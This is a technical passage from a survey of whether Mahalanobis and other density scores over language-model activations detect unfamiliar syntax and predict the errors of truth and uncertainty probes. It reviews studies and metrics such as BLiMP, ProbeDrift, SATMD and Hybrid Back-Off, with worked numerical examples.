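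Hofmann and colleagues could detect the missed news articles once they replaced the plain average over tokens with their learned weights, which raised the AUROC for CNN and the *Daily Mail* from 0.690 to 0.975.

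## Controlled sentence tests: does a change of syntax move the score?

Comparing two text collections can't show whether a score responds to syntax, because the collections differ in too many other ways. Using a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, removes most of these differences. An example is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". If a score is consistently higher for the ungrammatical sentence in such pairs, topic and genre can't be the reason.

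*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to directly testing distance scores on such pairs. It used versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation, far fewer than in Llama-3.1-8B. BERT and RoBERTa process a whole text at once, so "casseroles" can get an unusual activation because of the "disgusts" that follows. In a model that processes text from left to right, an error can affect only its own activations and those of later tokens.

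### A Gaussian for every layer

At each layer, Li, Zhu and colleagues fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the activations of every token in 1,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, a broad sample of English. Accuracy stopped improving at about that number of sentences. The sentences averaged about 15 tokens, so there were roughly 15,000 activations in 768 dimensions, enough to invert the covariance matrix directly. A probe builder who stores only the last token of 1,000 statements would have just 1,000 activations.

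The score of a sentence with token activations x₁ to xₙ is the sum

S = Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ)

Apart from a constant for each token, this is half the sum of the squared Mahalanobis distances.

The main test was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs built from templates, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A pair counts as correct if the unacceptable sentence scores higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. With RoBERTa, accuracy reached 0.830 at layer 11. The probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to the words themselves had reached 0.801.

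The researchers then compared three kinds of anomaly, using parts of BLiMP and sentences from seven psycholinguistic studies. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on some of them. It also gives RoBERTa's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank test, where an answer counted as correct if the model gave the right word a higher probability than the wrong one.

| What is wrong | Example | Density score | Filling the blank |
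|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb disagree | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| Determiner and noun disagree | "Craig explored that grocery stores" | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Wrong verb form | "The cats won't eating the food" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noun can't do what the verb describes | "Amanda was respected by some picture" | 0.767 | 0.754 |
| Verb doesn't suit its subject | "The plane … laughed on the runway" | 0.906 | 0.981 |
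| Unlikely person | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" | 0.485 | 0.939 |
| Roles swapped | "which waitress the customer had served" | 0.432 | not tested |

The score detected errors of form almost perfectly and most errors of meaning, but it mostly failed on sentences that were merely implausible. Only one of the four commonsense sets, with 30 pairs, scored better than chance (0.750). For the set that includes the sheriffs example, the model had the relevant information, since it ranked the more typical word higher in 94% of the pairs when filling the blank, but the implausible sentences did not tend to lie farther from the reference set.

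A score that doesn't rise for false sentences such as "Paris is in Germany" suits a truth probe. The reference set already contains false statements, and flagging every falsehood would mean withholding half the probe's answers. The swapped roles are more worrying, because the two sentences use the same words in a different order to describe different events, and the score could not rank them. The evidence is thin, with only 44 pairs, and swapping the roles doesn't change the construction.

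### Which layers react

To compare layers, Li, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the score of each correct sentence from that of its faulty counterpart, then divided the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. In RoBERTa, this "surprisal gap" first appeared at layers 3 to 4 for errors of form and mostly at layer 9 or above for errors of meaning. For implausible sentences, it stayed near zero at every layer. One set of sentences with errors of meaning, such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", was an exception and produced a gap in early layers. In BERT and XLNet, only errors of form produced a gap, so the later response to meaning may depend on the model.

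The drawback of low layers is that the score there closely follows word frequency. Common tokens have activations near the centre of the Gaussian, and rare tokens lie at the edge. The correlation weakens towards the upper layers, though in BERT and RoBERTa a little of it remains even at the last layer. At a low layer, "The enzyme pepsin is in the stomach" could score high just because "pepsin" is a rare word, and a flag would respond to topic because topics differ in vocabulary. The last layer is also a poor choice, since accuracy on BLiMP dropped sharply there in all three models. The best layers were 9 in BERT, 11 in RoBERTa and 6 in XLNet.

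Accuracy also depended on the form of the covariance matrix. With RoBERTa, it was 0.830 with the full matrix, 0.755 with a diagonal one and 0.752 with a single variance for all directions. Scaling each of the 768 numbers separately added only 0.003, so nearly all the improvement came from the correlations between them. This makes sense because a plural noun and a singular verb are both common, and only their combination is unusual. Builders who choose a diagonal matrix because they have too few examples may lose much of the score's sensitivity to grammar.

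Other changes to the method made less difference. Accuracy was between 0.827 and 0.849 with mixtures of up to 16 Gaussians. Using the highest token score instead of the sum lowered accuracy to 0.773, perhaps because the highest score often belongs to a rare word that both sentences share.

### Ungrammatical sentences and unfamiliar constructions

"Paris are in France" contains an error, while "If Paris is in France, then Paris is in Europe" does not. Conditionals are common in a language model's training data, so the model need not represent this one as an error. It is unfamiliar only relative to the probe's training data, so a score could detect errors very well and still fail to flag it.

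The choice of reference set adds to the problem. The British National Corpus contains many negations, passives and conditionals, so they should score as ordinary under a Gaussian fitted to it. A probe's reference set might contain only plain affirmatives. That could make a conditional easier to detect, because less of the space counts as familiar, but the conditional also lacks whatever signal an error produces, which could make it harder to detect. The experiment can't show which effect is larger. Changing the reference text did affect accuracy, which was 0.840 with a Gaussian fitted to fiction and 0.795 with one fitted to speech.

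Whether a model has a general signal for odd syntax, or a separate one for each kind of error, matters for a flag that has to catch constructions nobody thought of. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, tested this with four changes to ordinary sentences:

- swapping a noun and its modifier ("a scarf yellow")
- moving the verb behind its object ("a man a bike rides")
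- exchanging the subject and object nouns ("a bike rides a man")
- breaking the agreement between subject and verb ("a man ride a bike")

The first three changes keep the same words. A classifier given only an average of context-free word vectors got exactly 50% right on them and 57% on agreement. Wu and Ettinger then trained classifiers on sentence vectors from several models, including GenSen, an older type of network whose training included grammatical parsing. For BERT, they averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens. They trained each classifier either on sentences with the same change as in the test or on a mixture of the other three.

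| Change in the test | BERT, same change | BERT, other three | GenSen, same change | GenSen, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and modifier | 83.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 55.5% |
| Verb and object | 93.6% | 83.6% | 87.8% | 60.6% |
| Subject and object | 81.2% | 72.6% | 62.3% | 53.0% |
| Agreement | 87.5% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 54.7% |

Classifiers trained on GenSen's vectors could detect each change, but training on one change helped little in detecting another. With BERT's vectors, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points in this transfer test but stayed well above chance, and training also transferred with RoBERTa's. So the newer models seem to have a shared signal for syntactic oddity, alongside cues specific to each change. Some of those cues are crude ones that depend on function words such as "the" and "of", since the classifiers became less accurate when Wu and Ettinger removed these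 words. The classifiers kept part of their success, which must have come from the order of the remaining words.

These classifiers were trained on about 71,000 labelled sentences, half of them faulty. A distance score uses no such examples, so it must detect a fault among all the other ways in which sentences vary. The results show that the activations contain information about the faults, even after averaging, but not that a distance score would detect them.

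Wu and Ettinger also ran the classifiers on 10,000 unaltered sentences. The three trained to detect word-order changes each flagged between 2.6% and 7.8% of them. With BERT, the reported rates imply that all three flagged about 66 of the same sentences, whereas independent classifiers would have agreed on fewer than one. Many of the shared examples were grammatical but hard to follow. One classifier also tended to flag sentences that end in a verb ("Slowly, the gatehouse rose") or begin with a phrase such as "Through their windows". The classifiers therefore respond to some unusual but correct syntax as well as to errors, though they flag only a small share of unaltered sentences.

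The agreement classifier did much worse, wrongly flagging 32% of the unaltered sentences with BERT and 22% with RoBERTa. Most of these had past-tense verbs, which are common in English but were scarce in the classifier's training data, and which do not change with the number of the subject. This is a small-scale case of the failure that a distance score is supposed to catch.

### How 97% of pairs can be right and 8% of errors caught

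A pair comparison also makes the task much easier than a real one. Both sentences share their topic, nearly all their words and usually their length, so everything that these contribute to the score cancels. A deployed flag sees one sentence, without its twin, and has to compare the score with a fixed threshold. Some invented scores show the difference:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | 950 |
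| The city of Paris are in France. | 961 |
| The city of Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso. | 1,060 |
| The city of Ouagadougou are in Burkina Faso. | 1,068 |

The faulty sentence has the higher score in both pairs, so paired accuracy is 100%. But a threshold low enough to flag both faulty sentences also flags the correct sentence about Ouagadougou, which contains rarer names with more tokens.

The same thing happens with larger numbers of sentences. Suppose the scores of correct sentences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50, and an error adds 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3. The faulty twin then scores higher in Φ(10/5.3), or 97%, of pairs. For a randomly chosen faulty sentence and an unrelated correct one,

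AUROC = Φ(10 / √(50² + 50² + 5.3²)) ≈ 0.56

A threshold with a false alarm rate of 5% lies at about 1,082 and catches only 7.5% of the faulty sentences. The mean difference in score is 1.9 times the standard deviation of the differences, the ratio used for the surprisal gap, but only 0.2 times the spread of the individual sentence scores, which is the spread that affects how well a threshold works.

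Li, Zhu and colleagues report only paired results, so the true AUROC for a single sentence could lie anywhere between this pessimistic example and about 0.97. A narrow reference set should help, because city statements built from one template vary less than sentences from the British National Corpus. But differences in sentence length would cause a new problem. In 768 dimensions, each familiar token adds 384 on average to half the summed squared distance, so "Paris is not in Australia" would score higher than "Paris is in Australia" just because it has one more word.

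For newer models, a density score over text can give a rough estimate of the difference. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built grammatical sentences from templates and ran them through six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one comparison, they replaced "and" with "that", turning chained clauses ("The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting") into nested ones ("The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting"). They also compared "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" with "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", where a clause interrupts the main sentence.

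The average surprisal per token (the logarithm of perplexity) was higher for the more complex construction in every model and both comparisons. In Llama-3-8B it rose from 7.74 to 7.98 for the interrupted sentences, with a standard error of 0.02 over 1,000 sentences. Multiplying the standard error by √1,000 gives a standard deviation of about 0.63 across sentences, so the two groups overlap heavily and the AUROC is only about 0.61. Across the six models, the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.67 for the interrupted sentences and 0.63 to 0.80 for the nested ones. These values are approximate because the standard errors are rounded to two decimals. They suggest that a change of construction can reliably shift the average without making single sentences easy to flag.

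### Tweets and random words

A second experiment measured absolute detection and separated vocabulary from word order more crudely. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, trained a network to label each word of a text with its part of speech. They then tried to detect two kinds of unfamiliar text from the network's activations: tweets, which differ from the training text in genre, vocabulary and spelling, and strings of random words from the training vocabulary, which have no grammar.

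Their score, DIME, measures what principal component analysis throws away. It finds the k directions along which the reference set is most spread out, projects a new activation onto them, and takes the length of what remains:

DIME(x) = ‖x − V Vᵀ x‖

The columns of V are the k directions kept by PCA. Sjögren and Trygg chose k so that these directions accounted for 99% of the variation. If the reference set spreads along the first of two axes, and V keeps only that axis, the point (4, 0) scores 0 and the point (0, 2) scores 2. The score can therefore detect constructions that shift activations along directions PCA discards.

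Each whole text got one distance, computed from the largest value of each feature over all its words. DIME detected tweets with a PR-AUC of 93% but random word strings with only 59%, and no other distance score exceeded 50% on the random strings. PR-AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged texts that really are OOD) against recall (the share of OOD texts that get flagged). Random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of OOD texts in the test, so a PR-AUC of 59% is not equivalent to an AUROC of 0.59.

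Yet DIME detected both kinds of text reliably when Sjögren and Trygg scored each word separately. The activations of single words contained the information about broken grammar, but most of it disappeared when the activations were merged into one vector, whether by averaging or by taking the largest values. Tweets remain detectable after merging because they have odd words throughout, whereas random strings are harder to detect because their words are ordinary and only the order is wrong.

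A random string is a much more drastic change than any real construction, so if merged activations barely reveal the complete loss of grammar, they are unlikely to reveal a passive. But the network was small and learned only to label parts of speech. A language model's activations carry far more context, so the same numbers may not hold for one.

### How much of an activation is syntax

The theory of Mahalanobis distance predicts that a construction is hard to detect if it changes only a small part of the activation. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) measured the size of that part in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters.

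They grouped about 2,100 short sentences into 96 patterns by their sequence of parts of speech. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "You could neatly arrange the items" share a pattern but no topic. For each sentence, they computed a *syntax centroid* by averaging the activations of the other sentences with the same pattern, assuming that differences in meaning would average out. They computed a meaning centroid by averaging the activations of the sentence's translations into six languages. Together, the two centroids accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of an activation in the central layers. Syntax contributed more than meaning in early layers but less in central ones.

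This is not the share of variance that syntax explains, which would help to predict whether a distance score can detect syntax but was not measured here. Squared length includes whatever all the sentences have in common, and both centroids can too, whereas a Mahalanobis distance subtracts the common mean first. In a control, removing the centroid of an unrelated pattern also made sentences with matching syntax less similar, though usually by less, which suggests that the centroids do contain something common to all the sentences.

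A linear classifier identified a sentence's syntactic pattern, out of 96, with an accuracy of 0.85. Accuracy fell to 0.10 when Acevedo and colleagues removed each sentence's component along its syntax centroid, but stayed at 0.85 when they removed the meaning centroid instead. The syntax centroids therefore contained most of what the classifier needed, and syntax is easy to read from the activations and partly separate from meaning. This helps a builder who has labelled examples of a construction, but it is little evidence of how a score computed without such examples would behave.

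Their results also help in choosing which vector to score. They compared the neighbourhoods of two sets of sentences with matching syntax, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the nearest neighbours coincide. Concatenating the activations of the last six tokens gave a similarity above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging them instead lowered the similarity throughout the network, although it stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, averaging increased the similarity. An average therefore reflects meaning more than syntax, and a distance computed from it will probably be sensitive to topic as well. In informal tests, the last token alone, which most truth probes use, showed similar patterns but a weaker signal.

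In *Disentangling Semantics and Syntax in Sentence Embeddings with Pre-trained Language Models*, Huang, Huang and Chang (2021) tried to remove syntax from sentence vectors by training a network called ParaBART on pairs of paraphrases. ParaBART must produce the second sentence from a vector for the first and a syntax tree for the second. Because the tree supplies the syntax, the vector only needs to supply the meaning. A second network is trained to predict the first sentence's syntax from the vector, and ParaBART is trained to make that prediction fail.

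| Test | Average BART activations | ParaBART |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting two swapped neighbouring words | 90.5% | 72.4% |
| Identifying the main parts of the sentence | 80.1% | 67.2% |
| Recognising paraphrases with the same main parts | 72.3% | 76.5% |
| Recognising paraphrases with different main parts | 64.1% | 72.7% |

The last two rows give evidence about distance. Huang and colleagues classified two questions as paraphrases if the angle between their vectors was small enough. With ordinary activations from BART, an older language model, accuracy dropped by 8 percentage points when the paraphrases differed in structure, compared with 4 points for ParaBART. Changing the syntax while keeping the meaning roughly constant therefore moves ordinary activations apart. The effect is modest, and paraphrases that differ in structure may also differ more in their words.

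For a flag on a truth probe, a useful vector would keep the syntax and drop the meaning, so that a new topic no longer raises the score. ParaBART's vector does the opposite. Subtracting meaning centroids, as Acevedo and colleagues do, could conceivably produce such a vector, but it would require translating every input six times.

### Matched constructions in recent models

Several 2026 studies test models that read from left to right, the type that most probes use, on sentences that differ in construction but not in content. None appears to fit a distance or density score to the activations of one construction and test it on another. They measure something related, so their findings may not apply to these scores.

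The clearest example comes from Baroni and colleagues, who compared last-token activations for thousands of pairs of active and passive sentences, such as "The waiter that Bill humiliated was snickering" and "The waiter that was humiliated by Bill was snickering." They found a sentence's nearest neighbour among the active sentences, then checked how close the passive versions of both were in rank. A value of 0 means that neighbours stay neighbours, and 1 means that the two arrangements are unrelated. The value was close to 0 in all six models.

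This finding rules out a reshuffling of the sentences but doesn't show how far they moved, because the measure ignores any shift that all passives share. A distance score might therefore still detect the change of voice. Suppose three active sentences have activations at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and their passive versions are at 100, 101 and 103. Each sentence has the same neighbours in both versions, so the measure gives 0, yet any distance score fitted to the actives would flag every passive. If the passives were at 0.1, 1.1 and 3.1, the measure would also give 0, but the score would flag none of them.

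Baroni and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each set of activations. From the middle layers on, the dimension was higher for nested clauses than for clauses joined by "and", so nested sentences occupy activation space differently. The difference was clear with four clauses, weaker with three, and slight or absent with two. Most sentences given to a truth probe have one or two clauses.

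Other papers offer useful materials for these tests. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) compares active and passive sentences in 12 models and 10 languages, with 200 pairs per language, and measures how the pattern of connections between tokens changes in layers 2 to 5. Its pairs are matched for length in tokens, which removes the extra-word problem that affects negation and most passives. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) has a language model switch statements between active and passive voice, or turn them into clefts ("It is Paris that is in France"), under strict instructions to change nothing else. *Light or Full Verb?* (2026) examines whether the activations for verb phrases in active and passive sentences fall into separate clusters, in three languages. This is closer to the question of distance, but the paper contrasts verbs with little meaning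 of their own, as in "take a walk", with ordinary verbs.

There is also behavioural evidence that switching between active and passive voice can affect a model's accuracy. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people and language models had to generalise an invented verb, "blorked", between active and passive sentences. The models were reliably less accurate on passive test sentences than on active ones, while people showed no reliable difference. A probe on such a model might also be less accurate on passive sentences, whether or not a distance score marks them as unfamiliar.

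The missing experiment would take fairly little work. A builder could fit a score to plain city statements and apply it to negations, passives, clefts, questions and conditionals about the same cities, and to plain statements about other topics. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) borrows a design from psycholinguistics that would sharpen the comparison. It crosses four verbs with four constructions to make 16 sentences, then checks whether activations group by verb or by construction. For a truth probe, cities and enzymes could replace the verbs. The builder would use held-out sentences to set a common threshold, then count how many sentences of each kind score above it, judging each sentence without a matched version for comparison.

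## Studies of probes: does distance predict their mistakes?

A distance score measures whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether the probe is wrong about it. The probe can be right about an unfamiliar topic and still misjudge a plain statement about an obscure city.

Suppose the city probe classifies 900 familiar statements and 100 unfamiliar ones, with a 5% error rate on the familiar ones, and a perfect OOD detector withholds the probe's answers on the unfamiliar ones. If the probe errs on 20% of the unfamiliar statements, the detector catches 20 of the 65 errors and withholds 80 correct answers, and accuracy on the remaining answers rises from 93.5% to 95%. If the probe errs on 60% of them, the same detector catches 60 of 105 errors, and accuracy rises from 89.5% to 95%. The detector's AUROC is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't measure how useful the detector is.

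Most studies that measure errors directly use a neighbouring kind of probe, which predicts whether a language model's own answer is right.

### A common test for 2,000 probes

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 such probes in their evaluation framework, ProbeDrift. A language model answers a question or summarises a text, and the probe predicts the quality of the output from the model's activations during the task. The main measure of quality is AlignScore, in which a second model estimates whether the output agrees with a reference answer.

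Their results are prediction-rejection ratios (PRR). To compute one, they rank the answers by the probe's uncertainty, reject the most uncertain first, and record the average quality of the remaining answers after each rejection. The area under that curve is AUC_unc, and

PRR = (AUC_unc − AUC_rnd) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_rnd)

where AUC_rnd is the area for rejection in random order and AUC_oracle the area for rejecting the worst answers first. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one 0, and a ranking that is worse than random scores below 0.

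For example, a probe might score two right and two wrong answers, then reject a wrong one, a right one and the other wrong one, in that order. The share of right answers among those that remain starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.67, 0.5 and then 1, which averages 0.67. The ideal order rejects both wrong answers first and gives 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.79. Random rejection averages 0.5. The PRR is therefore (0.67 − 0.5)/(0.79 − 0.5), or about 0.57.

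Like the AUROC, the PRR depends only on the order of the answers, so it doesn't reveal overconfidence.

Every probe in the main experiments was trained on 1,800 examples, and only the source of the examples varied. The table gives the training data for SciQ, a set of science questions. The PRR values are averages with Llama-3.1-8B over SciQ and two other datasets with answers of about two words. Both probes are SAPLMA, the small nonlinear network that Azaria and Mitchell introduced, applied to activations averaged over the answer's tokens.

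| Setting | Training data for the SciQ test | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | SciQ | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One dataset, same task | medical questions | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | summaries of dialogues | 0.32 | 0.18 |

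The middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.46. Sequence probability, a much simpler measure of uncertainty, had a PRR of 0.57 on the same questions. It is the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to the tokens of its answer, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72. It needs no training, so a shift in training data can't affect it. The trained probe outperformed it only on data like the probe's own training data.

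The settings are ordered from mild to severe, but the results for the last three in the table don't follow that order, and the differences between them may be noise. When Stacey and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the different-task test with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.05 for an average over three datasets and 0.10 for SciQ alone. The fall from 0.63 is much larger than either standard deviation.

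On three collections with longer answers, averaging 37.5 words, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. This drop depends partly on the quality measure. When a language model judged quality in both training and testing, the probe scored 0.69 on biomedical questions in distribution, 0.31 in the leave-one-out setting and 0.46 after training on a different task.

Some design choices mattered only under a shift. Across six language models, middle-layer and last-layer probes had similar scores in distribution (0.59 and 0.55) but not after training on a different task (0.20 and 0.05). Averaging over the answer's tokens scored slightly higher than using the last token in distribution (0.59 and 0.57) and much higher on the different task (0.20 and 0.08). Four times as much training data raised Llama's different-task score only from 0.30 to 0.32. Averaging has a drawback for a builder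 who also wants to detect changes of grammar, because it dilutes a change confined to one or two tokens. But the probe and the distance score can use different vectors.

### Training a probe on distances

If raw activations transfer badly, one could train the probe on distances instead. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, on eleven datasets with models including Llama 3.1 8B.

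They first checked whether an ordinary distance predicts mistakes. They averaged each answer's activations and computed the Mahalanobis distance from that average to a reference set drawn from the same dataset. On most datasets the PRR was close to zero or negative. It was clearly positive only on a set of maths word problems, and even there sequence probability did better. An answer's distance from answers to similar questions therefore indicated little about whether it was right.

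Distances for single tokens worked better on nearly every dataset. The full method has four steps:

1. Take the good answers in the training data (exact matches, or answers with an AlignScore above 0.3), and fit a mean and covariance to their tokens' activations at each layer.
2. For a new answer, compute the Mahalanobis distance of every token at every layer, then average over the tokens. With Llama's 32 layers, this gives 32 numbers.
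3. Reduce these numbers to ten with PCA, because distances at different layers are strongly correlated.
4. Use a linear regression to predict the answer's quality from the ten numbers.

Vazhentsev and colleagues fit the regression on a different part of the training data than they used to estimate the mean and covariance, because the activations used for that estimate have artificially small distances. They call the method SATMD, or SATRMD when it uses relative Mahalanobis distances.

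Leaving bad answers out of the reference set raised the PRR of token distances by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets. The score then measures distance from inputs that the model handled well, which is closer to what a builder wants than distance from all familiar inputs. Someone building a truth probe could do something similar by keeping in the reference set only statements that the probe classified correctly when they were held out of its training.

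On familiar data, SATMD scored higher than the sequence probability on the maths problems (0.587 against 0.380) and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (0.623 against 0.405). It scored much lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (0.293 against 0.687).

ProbeDrift averages results over short-answer datasets only. SATMD scored 0.30 in distribution and 0.35 in the leave-one-out setting. It scored −0.15 after training on a single dataset for the same task, which means the answers with the safest scores were somewhat worse than average. It scored 0.21 and 0.15 in the two settings where the training and test tasks differed.

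It may seem odd that a method built from distances should fail on unfamiliar data. But the regression can give some layers' distances a negative weight. Suppose it has learned

uncertainty = 0.5·A − 0.4·B

where A and B are the distances at two layers. A familiar answer with distances of 10 and 10 gets an uncertainty of 1. An answer from a new dataset with distances of 30 and 40 gets −1, so the regression rates it as safer although it is farther away at both layers. SATMD is a probe that happens to take distances as input, and the relation between those distances and correctness can change from one dataset to another, like any other relation a probe learns.

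Vazhentsev and colleagues also combined their scores with the sequence probability. Stacey and colleagues describe this hybrid method, HUQ, as using the sequence probability alone for familiar inputs and also using the trained score for unfamiliar ones. In the original leave-one-out test, HUQ with SATRMD scored 0.644 on SciQ, compared with 0.582 for the sequence probability, and 0.770 on MMLU, compared with 0.405. Vazhentsev and colleagues interpret this as strong generalisation. In ProbeDrift, HUQ with SATMD also did well in the leave-one-out setting, at 0.59, but it fell to −0.14 after training on one dataset for the same task. HUQ relies most on its trained component for unfamiliar inputs, where trained components are least reliable.

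### Moving weight from the probe to a fallback

Stacey and colleagues turned this around. Their Hybrid Back-Off (HBO) uses Mahalanobis distance to move weight away from the trained probe as inputs become less familiar. It ranks the new input's distance among the distances of the N training examples and converts the rank r into a fraction:

R = r/(N + 1)

The weight on the sequence probability is

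W = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and W = 1 otherwise

and the final uncertainty is

(1 − W)·(uncertainty from the probe) + W·(uncertainty from the sequence probability)

With 1,800 training examples, an input with the 450th-smallest distance has R = 0.25, so the sequence probability gets a weight of 0.75 and the probe 0.25. The probe contributes nothing for inputs farther away than the median training example. The median distance would be a very strict abstention threshold, because it would flag at least about half of all familiar inputs.

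The short-answer results for both language models were:

| Setting | Llama: probe | Llama: sequence probability | Llama: HBO | Gemma: probe | Gemma: sequence probability | Gemma: HBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
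| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Under the three larger shifts, HBO scored exactly what its fallback scored, so the distance must have placed nearly every new input beyond the training median, where the probe has no weight. Half the training examples also lie beyond that median, so this alone doesn't show that the new inputs were unusually far away. A simpler version of HBO provides better evidence. It weights the sequence probability by R and the probe by 1 − R, so the probe drops out only when R is close to 1. This version also scored 0.57 with Llama in all three settings, which suggests that most of the new inputs were farther away than almost all the training examples.

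The distance distinguished new datasets and tasks from familiar ones, but that did not amount to predicting individual mistakes. When every input lies far away, the distance does not help choose between them, and deleting the probe would also give 0.57. HBO's advantage over deleting the probe is that it keeps the probe for familiar data, where the probe helps.

The leave-one-out setting is more interesting because HBO still used the probe for some inputs. With Llama, HBO beat both of its components, but with Gemma it did slightly worse than the sequence probability alone. Even the gain with Llama may have little to do with distance, because averaging two imperfect rankings often improves on both. A fixed blend with equal weights would be the natural comparison.

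These results don't isolate the effect of syntax, because moving a probe from dialogue summaries to science questions also changes the task and the subjects and makes the answers much shorter. Any of these changes could have affected the distance. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their grades of shift mix several factors, including answer length, domain and difficulty. A test of syntax would keep the SciQ questions and change only their sentence structure, for instance from "What gas do plants absorb?" to "Which gas is absorbed by plants?"

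The other weakness is the fallback, the sequence probability, which on long answers had a PRR of −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma. In distribution, switching to it lowered the score from the probe's 0.32 to 0.20 with Llama and to 0.03 with Gemma. A correct warning does harm if the system then relies on something worse than the probe. This matters for truth probes because the obvious equivalent fallback is the probability of the statement itself, which Marks and Tegmark found misleading for negated city statements.

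HBO also needs the whole test set at once, which is a practical obstacle, because it converts both uncertainties to ranks within that set before blending them. The distance rank doesn't have this problem because it uses only the training examples. A deployed system could instead rank the two uncertainties against a stored set of familiar answers, though that would be a different method from the one tested.

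### Error against density, and what predicts transfer

None of these experiments plots a fixed probe's error rate against the distance of individual inputs. Haller and colleagues come closest. They altered true and false statements in several ways and plotted a truth probe's AUROC against average perplexity, with one point for each version of a dataset.

The AUROC of a nonlinear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity when inputs were altered with typos, extra punctuation or "Yoda" word order. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUROC more but did not measurably raise perplexity, and negation changed neither AUROC nor perplexity.

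The Yoda result is the best evidence here that a density score and a probe's error can rise together when syntax changes. But Yoda word order is rare in English, and perplexity may stay low for a common construction, such as the passive, that is missing only from the probe's training data.

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on each altered version, so the unchanged AUROC on negations shows only that true and false negations are still separable. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, probes trained only on affirmatives did fail on negations. If the models in the two studies behave alike, a flag based on perplexity would have missed that failure. A flag based on distance from the probe's own training activations might have caught it, but these plots don't test that.

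The relationship between density and error also varies across models and subjects. The fitted slope of AUROC against perplexity was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and only −0.07 for the smallest Gemma 3 model tested (4 billion parameters). Among the subjects in MMLU, electrical engineering started with high perplexity but degraded little, while US history started with lower perplexity and degraded sharply. A threshold that works for one subject or model may therefore correspond to a very different error rate in another.

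Another quantity does predict a probe's performance on new data almost perfectly, but it is a property of probes and not of inputs. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on dataset A and another on dataset B and compared their weight vectors:

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Across pairs of datasets, this similarity explained 98% of the variance in the AUROC of transferred probes. Ordinary cosine similarity, which leaves out Σ, explained 56%.

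Σ matters because two probes can rank almost all inputs alike even when their ordinary cosine similarity is low. For example, w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted similarity is 0.98, because the probes differ only along the second axis, where the activations hardly vary. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) used the ordinary version and found similarities below 0.5 for most pairs of truth probes, with good transfer only between aligned ones. Its general pattern agrees with that of Ying and colleagues, but low ordinary similarities can exaggerate how much two probes differ.

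Ying and colleagues' Mahalanobis cosine similarity weights directions in the opposite way to Mahalanobis distance. It multiplies by the covariance, so high-variance directions count most, whereas the distance divides by it. In their data, the activations effectively varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so directions that have almost no effect on whether the probe transfers can dominate a Mahalanobis distance over all 8,192.

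However, the similarity can't serve as a flag, because computing it requires training a second probe on labelled examples from the new dataset. Anyone who has those labels can measure the first probe's accuracy directly.

### Bayesian probes

A Bayesian probe uses a distribution of weight vectors that fit the training data, instead of a single one. Their predictions are similar for inputs near that data but can differ for inputs far from it, so the spread of the predictions is a built-in measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

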